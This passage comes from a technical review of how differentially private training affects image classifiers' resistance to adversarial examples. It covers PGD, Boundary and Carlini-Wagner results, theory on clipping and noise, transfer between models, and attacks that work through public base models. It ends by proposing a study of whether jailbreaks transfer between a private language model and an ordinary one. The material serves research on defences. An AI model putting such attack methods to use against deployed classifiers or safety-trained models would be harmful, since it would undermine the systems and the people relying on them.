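PGD's success against these three models levelled off, even with more steps or a larger γ. The Boundary Attack did at least as well as PGD, although it uses only the model's predictions. Most of the gradients inside the networks were zero and the rest were extremely large, which is consistent with the explanation of vanishing and exploding gradients.

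The Carlini-Wagner distances, by contrast, are longer for the private models than for the ordinary model, which would normally mean that the private models are harder to fool. But the attack returns only the smallest perturbation it has found, and a smaller one may exist. Like PGD, it follows gradients, but the rounding problem above affects it less because it works directly with the class scores. It still has no direction to follow where the gradients are zero, and where they are huge it can step past a nearby adversarial example to a more distant one.

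The Boundary Attack's results show that Carlini-Wagner missed closer adversarial examples. For the model with C = 5, the Boundary Attack found adversarial examples within a distance of 1 for 95.3% of the digits and within 2 for another 4.4%. The remaining 0.3% cannot be further away than 28, the largest l2 distance possible between two images of this size. The true average distance is therefore at most about 1.13, below Carlini-Wagner's 1.34 if that figure is an average over similar digits. For the model with C = 7, Carlini-Wagner erased several digits completely, leaving black images, although much smaller changes were enough for almost every digit.

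A software error may explain part of PGD's failure. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found that PGD in four popular libraries returned the last image it reached, even when an earlier image had fooled the model and the last one did not. Foolbox, which Boenisch and colleagues used, was one of the four. Very large gradients could make this error more common by pushing an image in and out of the wrong class. The error would not affect the Boundary Attack's results, which are the main evidence that the models are fragile. Pintor and colleagues also propose automatic checks, and the one for gradients of exactly zero would probably have flagged many digits here.

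Zero gradients could also explain the apparent robustness in the earlier study. If an image's gradient is exactly zero, FGSM leaves the image unchanged at any γ, so accuracy cannot fall below the share of images that have zero gradients and are classified correctly. If that share grows with C, accuracy settles at a higher level, as Tursynbek and colleagues observed. Boenisch and colleagues also think masking is the likely reason. But they tested their own networks, and their version of LeNet did not show the effect, so the explanation for the 2020 models remains an inference.

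*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) misreports the strongest of these figures. It cites Boenisch and colleagues for a rise in "MIA success rates" from 19% to 95% under DP-SGD, where MIA stands for membership inference attack. The percentages are Boundary Attack success rates at γ = 1, with 19% for the ordinary custom network and 95% for the masked model with C = 5. Read literally, the claim would mean that private training exposed the training records, which the experiment did not test.

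### A theoretical account

Boenisch and colleagues suggest that private models are easier to fool because their gradients are larger. In the first dense layer, gradients ranged from −10 to 10 without privacy and from −200 to 200 in the private custom networks. This agrees with Demontis and colleagues' argument that the size of the target model's gradient limits the effect of a small perturbation.

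Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, derived a related result for a simplified network. Each input in their model has one patch with a useful feature and one with random noise. They proved that a perturbation of size γ, measured in the l_p norm, raises an upper bound on the loss by an amount of the order of

γ · d^(1−1/p) · (T·C/m + √(T·d)·σₙ/m + √d·σ₀),

where d is the size of a patch, T the number of training steps, m the number of neurons per class, σₙ the noise added to each weight update before the learning rate, and σ₀ the spread of the starting weights. In standard DP-SGD, σₙ is σC divided by the batch size. The first two terms therefore both grow with C, as vulnerability did in most of the digit experiments. The intuition is that training noise builds up in the weights as patterns unrelated to any class, and a perturbation can exploit those patterns.

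The theory shows how noise could harm robustness, but not that it must, because a higher upper bound on the loss doesn't prove a higher loss. The experiments give limited support. On artificial data, more noise increased the loss under PGD for some groups of inputs. With ε = 3 and γ = 4/255, an attack reduced the accuracy of private models from 97% to 95% on MNIST and from 58% to 3% on CIFAR-10. Xu and Chen report no results for ordinary models for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the drop on CIFAR-10 came from private training.

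### How far the digit results reach

Both sets of attack results come mainly from small networks and 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images. The X-ray in the earlier examples has more than 300 times as many pixels, and neither study tested the kind of network a hospital would use.

Boenisch and colleagues do not report each model's test accuracy, although *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends doing so. They attack only correctly classified digits, which keeps ordinary errors out of the count, but a less accurate model may also be closer to a mistake on the digits it gets right. A fairer comparison would include a non-private model with the same accuracy as the private one, for example one whose training stopped early. The tables also give only one figure per setting, so they do not show how much the results would vary with a new random seed.

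The fixed learning rate matters most for interpreting the effect of the clipping norm C. Boenisch and colleagues kept the rate at 0.05 throughout, so raising C from 1 to 10 also made the noise in every weight update ten times as large. A developer could offset that by lowering the learning rate. Bu and Zhang varied both settings and obtained private models that resisted PGD better than ordinary ones. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still cites both findings together.

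## How clipping, noise and learning rate decide the robustness of a private model

Bu and Zhang (2022) trained private classifiers with the same ε. Under the same attack, their accuracy ranged from 0.16% to about 69%, depending on the clipping norm C and the learning rate η. Xu and Chen's bound, by contrast, suggests that privacy noise makes networks easier to fool. The two results are compatible if robustness depends on how much noise reaches the weights, which ε alone does not determine.

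### A classifier with one learned number

Bu and Zhang's theory concerns points in two classes. Every coordinate of a point is normally distributed, with mean θ in class +1 and −θ in class −1. The standard deviation is s in class −1 and K·s in class +1, with K > 1, so class +1 is more spread out and harder to classify. The classifier sums the coordinates, adds an intercept b and outputs the sign of the result. Its weights are all fixed at 1, and training adjusts only b.

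Take a single coordinate with θ = 1, s = 0.2 and K = 4. Class −1 then clusters tightly around −1 and class +1 loosely around 1. The most accurate border between them lies at −0.50, much closer to the tight cluster. An attacker with γ = 0.2 can move every point 0.2 towards the border. That is a whole standard deviation for class −1 but only a quarter of one for class +1, so the attack hurts the tight class more. The best border against this attack is further from the tight class, at −0.36. Bu and Zhang's formulas give these results:

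| Border | Intercept b | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 0.50 | 98.2% | 94.1% |
| −0.36 | 0.36 | 97.7% | 95.6% |

Ordinary training moves away from the robust border. Points on the wrong side of the border, or close to it, have large gradients, and points far on the right side have almost none. The spread-out class has more points with large gradients, so its gradients outweigh those of the other class and increase b again. A small clipping norm cuts the gradients to the same length, so a badly misclassified point has no more influence than any other. The two classes can then balance at the robust border.

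Bu and Zhang prove that any private intercept below the most accurate one is the best intercept for some γ. In a simulation with 10,000 points and ε = 15, private training produced an intercept close to the best one for γ = 0.075.

This argument shows that training can stay at a robust intercept, but not that it will reach one. If every gradient has the same length and the classes are equally large, the gradients cancel at every intercept. The final intercept then depends on where training starts and on the gradients that are too short to be clipped. The derivation also sets the noise to zero, on the grounds that noise does not change the average gradient, and it fixes the weights, so noise could not disturb them. The model therefore leaves out the most likely cause of harm in the digit experiments, where noise affected every weight of the network.

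### Equal privacy, different robustness

Bu and Zhang copied the set-up for their main experiment from *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (2020). A frozen network, pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs, turns each CIFAR-10 picture into 4,096 features. DP-SGD trains only a linear layer that uses these features to sort the pictures into ten classes, so about 41,000 weights depend on the private data.

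Bu and Zhang trained one group of models with the settings that the 2020 paper reported as having the highest accuracy at ε = 2. For another group, they searched for the values of C and η that gave the highest robust accuracy at γ = 2/255. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly under 20 steps of PGD in the l∞ norm. Figures for the same settings differ by a few tenths of a percentage point between the paper's tables.

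| Training | No attack | γ = 2/255 | γ = 4/255 | γ = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private (ε = 2), tuned for accuracy | 92.87 | 33.21 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Private (ε = 2), tuned for robustness | 89.86 | 81.04 | 68.85 | 1.20 |
| Ordinary, tuned for accuracy | 94.55 | 59.56 | 15.99 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary, tuned for robustness | 94.31 | 79.59 | 53.56 | 0.00 |

Tuning the private model for accuracy gained three points on unaltered pictures but removed almost all its robustness at 4/255. Bu and Zhang suggest that unsuitable settings led earlier studies to find private models fragile.

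They isolated the learning rate by scaling every example's gradient to length 1, which leaves no clipping norm to choose. The next table gives accuracy without an attack and robust accuracy at γ = 2/255, with ordinary training for comparison. Ordinary training does not scale gradients, so the same learning rate η can produce different step sizes in the two kinds of training.

| Learning rate η | Private: accuracy | Private: robust accuracy | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: robust accuracy |
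|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 84.36 | 75.45 | – | – |
| 1/64 | 89.45 | 81.03 | – | – |
| 1/16 | 91.76 | 78.87 | 94.31 | 79.57 |
| 1/4 | 92.54 | 58.29 | 94.46 | 66.20 |
| 1/2 | 92.70 | 26.97 | 94.60 | 55.87 |
| 2 | – | – | 94.21 | 41.75 |

High learning rates reduced robustness in ordinary training too, so privacy noise cannot be the only cause. The invented X-ray classifier with a broad shadow and a faint texture suggests another cause. If both weights start at zero, the first steps increase each weight in proportion to the difference between the class means, so the shadow's weight grows 20 times as fast as the texture's. If training stops at this stage, the classifier is right 84% of the time, and 82% of the time under an attack with γ = 0.1. Longer training or larger steps eventually lead to the most accurate weights, which give 92% accuracy but only 47% under the same attack. A low learning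 rate may therefore protect a model in the same way as stopping early, though Bu and Zhang did not test this explanation.

### The product of clipping norm and learning rate

When the clipping threshold C is so small that it shortens nearly every gradient, the size of a training step is proportional to C times the learning rate η, so halving C and doubling η changes almost nothing. This explains why the good settings form a diagonal band in Bu and Zhang's maps of robustness over C and η. They found that moving slightly off the band could sharply reduce robust accuracy while leaving ordinary accuracy about the same.

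The product of C and η also predicts results across the experiments. The accuracy-tuned private model used C = 0.1 and η = 4, which gives a product of 0.4. Its robust accuracy at γ = 2/255 was 33.21%, between the results for learning rates of 1/4 and 1/2 in the table above.

The same check reveals a probable error. For the robustness-tuned private model in the l∞ tests, the appendix lists η = 4 and C = 0.0625. Their product is 0.25, which should give a robust accuracy near 58%, not the reported 81%. For the l2 tests, the appendix lists η = 0.0625 and C = 0.25, whose product is 1/64, the best value in the table. The second pair is probably the better starting point for repeating the experiment.

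The rule does not hold for adaptive optimisers such as Adam and RMSprop, which divide each step by a running average of the size of past gradients. If the clipping threshold C shortens every gradient, it scales current and past gradients alike and cancels out, so only the learning rate η matters. This is consistent with Bu and Zhang's maps for Adam, which show little effect of C when C is small.

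### Limits of the CIFAR-10 result

The private models in this experiment were about as robust as an adversarially trained network in some tests, but the comparison covers only a last layer trained on frozen features. With the same σ and C, the noise vector for the layer's 41,000 weights is about 11 times shorter than the one for the 4.9 million weights of the Aachen X-ray classifier.

Some figures also suggest that the attack altered the 4,096 features instead of the photographs. Networks without adversarial training usually lose nearly all their accuracy when an attacker changes pixels by 4/255. Bu and Zhang cite a ResNet-50 that fell from 76.13% to 0% on ImageNet, but their ordinary linear layer kept 53.56%. The robustness-tuned private model kept 69.73% accuracy after one step of FGSM and 68.85% after 20 steps of PGD. Such a small difference is typical of a linear classifier but unusual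 for a deep network. If the attack did alter the features, the results measure the robustness of the last layer alone, and a change of 4/255 in every pixel could move the features by much more than that.

At γ = 2/255, the perturbation size used for tuning, the best private and ordinary models scored nearly the same (81.04% and 79.59%, respectively), but the private model was 4.5 points less accurate on unaltered pictures. The private model had a larger lead at 4/255, but the settings were chosen for 2/255, and an ordinary model tuned for 4/255 might score higher than the 53.56% reported. The search for the best private model also varied two settings, compared with only the learning rate for the ordinary model.

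All the attacks follow gradients, so gradient masking could make a model look more robust than it is. Masking seems unlikely in the robustness-tuned private model, because its accuracy falls almost to zero at 16/255, and an attack that adjusts its own step size also left it with 68.85% accuracy at 4/255. The accuracy-tuned private model does show one symptom of masking, since its measured accuracy in the l2 norm stayed at 9.49% when γ doubled from 1 to 2.

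There is little evidence that privacy noise itself improved robustness. At γ = 4/255, the robustness-tuned models kept 68.85% at ε = 2, 70.21% at ε = 4 and 71.08% at ε = 8, so robustness rose slightly as privacy weakened. In the two-class simulation, models trained with clipping but no noise were also at least about as robust as ordinary ones. Clipping and small steps more plausibly explain the benefit.

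Bu and Zhang also trained whole networks to detect smiles in CelebA, a collection of 200,000 photographs of faces. They used a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights and a vision transformer with 6 million, both pretrained on ImageNet. They did not search carefully for the most robust settings.

| Network | Training | No attack | γ = 2/255 | γ = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Private, ε = 2 | 80.10% | 1.26% | 0.01% |
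| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 91.91% | 1.19% | 0.00% |
| Vision transformer | Private, ε = 2 | 92.30% | 1.42% | 0.00% |
| Vision transformer | Ordinary | 92.87% | 0.08% | 0.00% |

Bu and Zhang describe the private networks as almost as robust as the ordinary ones, if not more so, but neither kind is very robust at these perturbation sizes. The difference is clearer under a weaker attack. With an l2 limit of 0.25, the ordinary ResNet-18 kept 66.89% accuracy and the private one with ε = 8 kept 57.40%. This gap of about 9.5 points was only 3.4 points before the attack.

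Small networks trained from scratch gave mixed results. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, the private network with ε = 2 kept 54.62% accuracy at γ = 8/255, compared with 47.24% for the ordinary one. On handwritten digits at γ = 16/255, the private network kept 77.67% at ε = 2 and 85.82% at ε = 8, compared with 82.06% for the ordinary one. Both experiments used settings tuned for accuracy, so training a whole network privately can improve robustness without a search for robust settings, but not reliably.

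The value ε = 2 covers only one training run and excludes the search for settings. Under the simplest accounting, the ε values of separate runs add up, so trying eight learning rates on the same records could bring the total to as much as ε = 16. Better accounting reduces this total. But because the most accurate and the most robust settings differ, a hospital that has already tuned its classifier for accuracy may need a second search for robustness.

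### The feature-to-noise ratio

Xu and Chen explain the effect of privacy noise with a quantity they call the feature-to-noise ratio:

F = ‖u‖₂ / σₙ.

Here u is the pattern that identifies a class, ‖u‖₂ is its length, and σₙ is the noise added to each weight in an update. The patterns in the artificial data had lengths between 0.5 and 4. With σₙ = 0.1, for example, the ratio would be 40 for the strongest pattern and 5 for the weakest. Noise does more damage when the ratio is low, so private training harms faint or rare patterns most.

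Their theorem on attacks adds two quantities. The first is an upper bound on the loss for unaltered inputs, which has three parts:

- the starting loss, which training reduces exponentially;
- an error from having only n training examples, proportional to 1/(√n·r·Λ);
- a privacy error, proportional to m/(r·Λ·F).

In these expressions, m is the number of neurons per class and r is the share of the training data that contains the pattern. Λ equals C divided by the typical size of an input, and a low Λ means clipping shortens gradients severely.

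The second quantity is the attack term introduced with the digit experiments. A perturbation p changes the input to a neuron by w·p, so a neuron with larger weights w reacts more strongly. The attack term bounds how large the weights can become. Clipped gradients may all point the same way, so their contribution, T·C/m, grows in proportion to the number of steps T. Noise partly cancels, so it contributes only √(T·d)·σₙ/m, where d is the size of a patch of the input. But σₙ must grow in proportion to √T to keep ε fixed over more steps, so the noise contribution then also grows in proportion to T. The last contribution, √d·σ₀, comes from the random starting weights.

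The theorem supports Bu and Zhang's advice to use a small clipping norm C. Replacing σₙ with σC/B in the privacy error, where B is the batch size, makes C cancel out, because Λ is proportional to C and F is proportional to 1/C. C remains in the attack term, so for a fixed ε, a smaller C lowers the bound on damage from attacks without changing the privacy error. However, it also slows learning and increases the error from limited data.

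An upper bound cannot prove harm, because the true loss under attack could stay at 0.3 while the bound rises from 1 to 2. Proving harm would require a lower bound for private models that exceeds the loss of an ordinary model under the same attack. Xu and Chen prove a lower bound only for unaltered inputs. Loss under attack cannot be smaller than loss on unaltered inputs, so noise must cause some harm, but that harm may consist entirely of errors on unaltered inputs. The upper bound also gives no useful figure for ordinary training, which has no clipping norm C, because the bound grows without limit as C does.

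In experiments on real images, Xu and Chen added a border around each picture and shrank the result back to the original size. This made the object smaller, which they treated as a lower feature-to-noise ratio. They trained all the networks privately, with ε = 3 and C = 0.1, and attacked them using PGD with γ = 4/255.

| Padding ratio | 0% | 26% | 50% | 62% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no attack | 97% | 97% | 95% | 94% | 86% |
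| Digits, under attack | 95% | 89% | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 58% | 54% | 51% | 48% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10, under attack | 3% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Ordinary training might produce a similar drop for small digits, because shrinking a digit leaves fewer pixels that identify it while the attacker can still change the whole image. Bu and Zhang's results allow a partial comparison, for digits without padding. At the same γ, the accuracy of their ordinary network fell from 99.24% to 97.88%, and that of their private network, with ε = 2, fell from 98.01% to 95.78%. The attack therefore lowered the private network's accuracy by less than one point more than the ordinary network's. On CIFAR-10, an accuracy of 3% under attack is about what one would expect from any network without adversarial training.

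Xu and Chen also show that public pretraining helps less when the private data look different from the public data. In one test they rotated the private images but not the pretraining images. A ResNet-18 reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without rotation, 66% at 22.5 degrees and 37% at 67.5 degrees. These figures measure accuracy without an attack, but the same limit may apply to Bu and Zhang's robust classifier, which took all its features from ImageNet. ImageNet is much closer to CIFAR-10 than to chest X-rays.

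Theoretical results on privacy noise are mixed. Xu and Chen cite Shi and colleagues (2026), who found that it can improve how well two-layer networks generalise to new data when the inputs have very many dimensions. Xu and Chen say their own result applies to moderate dimensions. Better generalisation would not necessarily make a network more resistant to attacks.

### The noise that reaches the weights

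Each DP-SGD update adds noise with standard deviation η·σ·C/B to every weight. If nothing corrected it, this noise would accumulate to a standard deviation of η·σ·C·√T/B over T steps. Since ε does not depend on η or C, two equally private models can have very different amounts of noise in their weights.

Boenisch and colleagues varied only σ and C, which makes their digit networks a good test. The table sorts their private models by accumulated noise and gives the Boundary Attack's success rate within an l2 limit of 1.

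| σ | C | Accumulated noise per weight | Custom network | LeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1 | 0.03 | 21.6% | 38.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.04 | 22.6% | 36.3% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.07 | 26.0% | 40.9% |
| 1.3 | 3 | 0.09 | 26.6% | 41.3% |
| 1.3 | 5 | 0.14 | 51.3% | 49.7% |
| 1.3 | 10 | 0.28 | 86.9% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.44 | 98.3% | 65.2% |
| 3 | 10 | 0.66 | 93.6% | 91.5% |

The attack's success rate almost always rises with accumulated noise. It does not track ε, which is the same in all four rows with σ = 1.3. The custom network with σ = 3 and C = 1 has a stricter privacy guarantee than any of those four, but the attack succeeded on only 26.0% of digits. A high clipping norm is not harmful by itself, since the attack succeeded on 17.0% of digits when the custom network was trained with clipping at C = 10 and no noise.

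Bu and Zhang's accuracy-tuned models fit the same pattern. They all used C = 0.1 and η = 4, so a smaller ε required a larger σ and put more noise into the weights. At γ = 2/255, robust accuracy was 68.90% at ε = 8, 57.80% at ε = 4 and 33.21% at ε = 2. The robustness-tuned models took much smaller steps, and their robust accuracy was between 81% and 83% at all three privacy levels, so a stricter guarantee reduces robustness much less when the steps are small.

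Accumulated noise is only a rough guide to robustness, because the same amount disturbs a network with small weights more than one with large weights. LeNet and the custom network also reacted differently to equal amounts. Low noise does not make a model robust, as the ordinary CelebA networks show. Noise helps explain why some private models are more fragile than ordinary ones, but ordinary models are fragile for other reasons.

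A hospital therefore needs C, η, the batch size and the number of steps, as well as ε, to judge how private training may have affected a model's robustness. An easy test of this explanation would be to retrain the custom digit network with σ = 1.3 and C = 10, but a learning rate of 0.005 instead of 0.05. This would leave ε unchanged and lower the accumulated noise from 0.28 to 0.03. The network might need more steps to reach the same accuracy, which would add some noise and raise ε. But if the Boundary Attack still succeeded on almost 87% of digits, accumulated noise could not be the main cause.

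## Transfer to and from differentially private models

Adversarial examples transfer in both directions between differentially private and ordinary digit classifiers. Boenisch and colleagues measured this transfer and concluded that examples transfer less well from private networks to ordinary ones than the other way round, that they transfer better among private networks than between private and ordinary ones, and that networks trained with a high clipping norm C are the easiest to fool. The published rates support the third conclusion, but the first two hold only for some values of C.

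### Transfer rates between five digit networks

The main experiment used five copies of the small custom network. One was trained normally and the other four with DP-SGD, using σ = 1.3 and C of 1, 3, 5 or 10, so all four have the same ε. The researchers made 1,000 adversarial examples on each copy, using 40 steps of PGD with γ = 0.3 in the l∞ norm, and tried them on the others. The table gives the percentage that fooled each target.

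| PGD examples made on | Ordinary | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 58 | 60 | 68 | 70 |
| C = 1 | 79 | 99 | 91 | 92 | 86 |
| C = 3 | 60 | 83 | 99 | 81 | 84 |
| C = 5 | 37 | 59 | 55 | 100 | 66 |
| C = 10 | 10 | 18 | 22 | 36 | 99 |

Of the examples made on the ordinary network, 70% fooled the C = 10 network, but only 10% transferred the other way. At C = 3 the two rates were equal. At C = 1, 79% transferred from the private network to the ordinary one and 58% from the ordinary network to the private one. The averages (64% from ordinary to private, 47% from private to ordinary) do not show this reversal.

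The second conclusion also depends on C. The transfer rate averages 64% over the twelve pairs of private networks, the same as from the ordinary network to the private ones. Against private targets, sources with C = 1 or C = 3 did much better than the ordinary network, the C = 5 source did about equally well, and the C = 10 source did much worse.

Private networks with a higher C were easier to fool with adversarial examples made on other networks. On average, examples from the other four networks fooled the ordinary network 47% of the time and the private ones 55%, 57%, 69% and 77% of the time, in order of increasing C.

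Boenisch and colleagues ran the same test with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which always fooled the source but rarely anything else.

| Carlini-Wagner examples made on | Perturbation size (l2) | Ordinary | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.20 | – | 4 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| C = 1 | 1.37 | 3 | – | 12 | 16 | 19 |
| C = 3 | 1.17 | 1 | 6 | – | 6 | 11 |
| C = 5 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 | 1 | – | 3 |
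| C = 10 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

### Perturbation sizes, weak targets and random noise

The Carlini-Wagner results are weak evidence about which networks make good sources, because perturbation size differed by a factor of three between sources. Examples from the source with the largest perturbations transferred best and those from the source with the smallest transferred worst, as one would expect even if training had no other effect. Boenisch and colleagues point out this problem and therefore ran the PGD test at a fixed γ.

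A smaller experiment used the three private networks with masked gradients and two ordinary networks, the custom one and LeNet. Examples made on the ordinary networks fooled the masked ones in 17% to 24% of cases, while examples made on the masked networks fooled the ordinary ones in 8% to 10%. The perturbations made on the private networks were larger (1.34 to 1.82, against about 1.2), so their size cannot explain why they transferred less. But examples transferred among the three private networks in 0% to 10% of cases, which contradicts the idea that private networks generally share adversarial examples.

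Weak targets are also a confound, because a network that is easy to fool raises every rate in its column of the PGD table. Sources should therefore be compared within a column, and the main result still holds when they are. The C = 1 network was the best source against every other network, and the C = 10 network was the worst. Against the ordinary target alone, the rates for four sources with the same ε ranged from 10% to 79%.

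Comparisons between targets must correct for how weak each one is. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes a measure that divides the change a transfer attack causes in the target's output by the change a white-box attack causes. Suppose the transfer attack causes a change of 2 in a sturdy network and 5 in a weak one, and the white-box attack causes changes of 8 and 20. Both ratios are 0.25, so the weak network is no more exposed to transfer than its general fragility implies. Dividing the published transfer success rates by the white-box rates would not make this correction, because white-box PGD fooled every network on at least 99% of digits. The correction requires the networks' outputs, or a smaller γ at which white-box attacks sometimes fail.

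Some of the errors may come from the size of the perturbation alone rather than from transfer. A shift of 0.3 in every pixel of a digit has an l2 norm of 8.4, and if the signs of the shifts are random, it moves the image by about 8.4/√784 = 0.3 in any given direction. The average distance to a Carlini-Wagner example was 1.20 for the ordinary network but only 0.45 for the C = 10 network, so random noise of this size might fool the C = 10 network on a fair number of digits. The PGD examples made on private networks also looked more like random noise than those made on the ordinary network. Boenisch and colleagues report no test with random noise, so the 77% average for the C = 10 target could include many errors that random noise would also cause.

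Ordinary mistakes on unaltered digits matter less. The tiny Carlini-Wagner perturbations made on the C = 10 network fooled none of the other four networks, so those networks must have classified nearly all of the original digits correctly.

The experiment also used only one trained network per setting. Sampling error on 1,000 digits is far too small to explain a gap between 58% and 79%, but a new random seed might change the gap. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) found noticeable differences between two source models trained in a similar way. All five networks presumably also learned from the same 60,000 digits, whereas two hospitals have different patients. Szegedy and colleagues' examples transferred much less between networks trained on different data.

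### Predictions of the linear account

In the linear account, the effect of a transfer attack depends on the size of the target's gradient and its alignment with the source's. Privacy noise changes both. Suppose every network's gradient is the sum of a shared pattern of length 1 and noise specific to that network. The noise has length a in the source and b in the target, and all of these vectors are at right angles to one another. An attack of l2 size γ then has these effects on the target's score:

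- transfer attack: γ / √(1 + a²)
- white-box attack: γ · √(1 + b²)

If an ordinary network has no noise and a private one has noise of length 2, an attack transferred from the ordinary network to the private one has an effect of γ, while the reverse transfer has an effect of only 0.45γ. A white-box attack on the private network has an effect of 2.24γ. This matches the asymmetry at high C. It also explains why the C = 10 network was easy to attack directly but a poor source of transferable attacks, since most of an attack on it exploits noise that no other network shares.

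The target's noise does not appear in the first formula because it makes the target's gradient larger but less aligned with the source's, and the two effects cancel. Large gradients, which Boenisch and colleagues suggest as a reason private networks are fragile, therefore don't by themselves explain why transfer attacks worked better on high-C targets. Another possible explanation is that noise leaves many digits close to a decision boundary, where a perturbation of the same size is more likely to change the predicted class.

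This simple model also wrongly predicts that the ordinary network should be the best source because it has no noise. The C = 1 network was better, possibly because of clipping. *Defense That Attacks* found a similar advantage for adversarially trained sources across 36 convolutional networks and transformers, and recommends that evaluators measure both a model's robustness to attack and how well its adversarial examples transfer. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) attributes the advantage of slightly robust sources to a trade-off in which robust training makes the source smoother but its gradients less similar to the target's.

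The digit results only partly fit that explanation. The custom network with C = 1 needed somewhat larger Carlini-Wagner perturbations than the ordinary one, so it may count as slightly robust. LeNet with C = 1 needed smaller ones, yet Boenisch and colleagues describe the transfer results on LeNet as similar, without publishing the rates. Tursynbek and colleagues also found much stronger curvature in a private network with the same σ and C, which is the opposite of smoothness. The experiment did not include a transfer test with clipping but no noise, which would have helped.

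### An experiment that would settle the question

No later study appears to have repeated these measurements by October 2026, either on larger images or on language models. Bu and Zhang use "transferability" to mean a private model's resistance to different kinds of attack, not transfer between models. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* ran AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, on models with other privacy defences and found that the models that leaked less were also easier to fool. Those attacks were direct, and none of the defences was differential privacy. The lack of repeat studies is not unusual for the field, since *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) notes that the reproducibility of work on differentially private machine learning has received little attention.

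A decisive experiment on X-rays would need five groups of classifiers with the same architecture:

1. ordinary training;
2. ordinary training that stops early, to match the private models' accuracy;
3. clipping without noise;
4. DP-SGD with a small product of C and the learning rate;
5. DP-SGD with the same ε but a large product.

Groups 2 to 5 should have about the same accuracy on unaltered images. Using five random seeds per group and two separate sets of patients gives 50 models and 2,450 ordered pairs of source and target. Multiple seeds are essential because a difference between two groups means little unless it is larger than the differences within each group.

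Researchers should test several values of γ, and at each value all the perturbations should have the same size in the same norm. Some values should be small enough that white-box attacks fail on part of the images. Researchers should count only images that both models classify correctly before the attack, and should test random noise of the same size on every target. They should also use at least one modern transfer attack besides PGD, and measure the size and alignment of the gradients for each pair of models.

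If group 4 gave better sources than groups 2 and 3, that would mean private training itself makes a published model more useful to attackers. If all three did equally well, the advantage would come from early stopping or clipping. If group 5 gave poor sources even against models trained on the same patients' data, that would support the noise explanation.

*VaultGemma* (2025) offers a starting point for studying transfer in language models. It presents an open model with 1 billion parameters, trained entirely with differential privacy on the same mixture of data as the ordinary Gemma 2 models. No published experiment seems to have tested whether jailbreaks transfer between VaultGemma and Gemma 2. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) covers seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so it does not include VaultGemma.

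A fair comparison would need an ordinary model of the same size and similar ability. Both models would also need the same training to refuse harmful requests, since a model without it has no refusals for a jailbreak to bypass. The method of judging answers needs checking too, because in the seven-model comparison the models' ranking changed with how the evaluators measured success.

### Private models built on a public base

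Many private models start from publicly pretrained weights. In *DPAdapter*, for example, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) pretrained a network on CIFAR-100 images, treated as public data, and then fine-tuned it with DP-SGD on three other datasets. Anyone who can download the public base model has a source model closely related to the private one, even if the private weights are never released.

The relationship is closest when the hospital trains only the last layer, as in Bu and Zhang's main experiment. The base then turns every image into the same features for the attacker as for the hospital, and the attacker lacks only the final weights. Even a poor guess at those weights can be enough. In an invented example, the base computes two features from two pixels, 10x₁ and x₂. The hospital's last layer subtracts the second feature from the first, and the attacker's adds them:

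- hospital's score: 10x₁ − x₂
- attacker's score: 10x₁ + x₂

The weights of the two last layers, (1, −1) and (1, 1), are at right angles, but the gradients with respect to the pixels, (10, −1) and (10, 1), have a cosine similarity of 0.98. An l2 attack made on the attacker's version therefore has 98% of the effect on the hospital's version that a white-box attack would have. The base is ten times as sensitive to the first pixel as to the second, so the difference between the last layers hardly matters as long as both give the first feature the same sign. DP-SGD noise in the last layer would not change the features.

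Attacks of this kind predate today's public base models. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (2018), Bolun Wang and colleagues showed that attackers could use a public "teacher" network to fool image classifiers built from it, even if they didn't have the classifiers' weights.

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues made a much larger comparison in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025). They fine-tuned 352 image classifiers from 21 public base models and tested about 20,000 source-target pairs that shared a base. Examples made on another descendant of the target's base worked almost as well as white-box attacks when only the target's last layers had been fine-tuned, but much less well when all its weights had been. Knowing the type of fine-tuning helped an attacker most, followed by knowing the target's training data, while the number of added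 layers hardly mattered.

They also tried an attack that requires only the base model and no information about the target's task. It uses PGD to push an image's features as far as possible from their original direction. The attack came close to white-box performance on average and usually beat attacks made on other descendants, regardless of how the target had been fine-tuned. Full fine-tuning is therefore a weaker defence than the tests with other descendants suggest.

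The claim that these attacks beat strong query attacks is less convincing. Arakelyan and colleagues allowed the query attack only 10 queries per image, although they write that such methods need between 1,000 and 100,000. They also count every wrong answer from the target toward the transfer rate, including mistakes it would have made without the attack. None of the targets was trained with differential privacy.

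*Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) studies attacks crafted on public vision transformers and used against models fine-tuned to classify images, find objects or outline them. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) studies a harder goal, where the attack must produce a chosen wrong answer without access to the target's task.

*SW-ProxyCE* (2026) is closer to the hospital's situation. It attacks models that read EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) without querying them, using only the public encoder they were built on. The paper calls these models "private" because their owners withhold the weights, not because of differential privacy. It concludes that withholding the weights does not necessarily prevent such attacks, and that one public encoder can expose many independently adapted systems.

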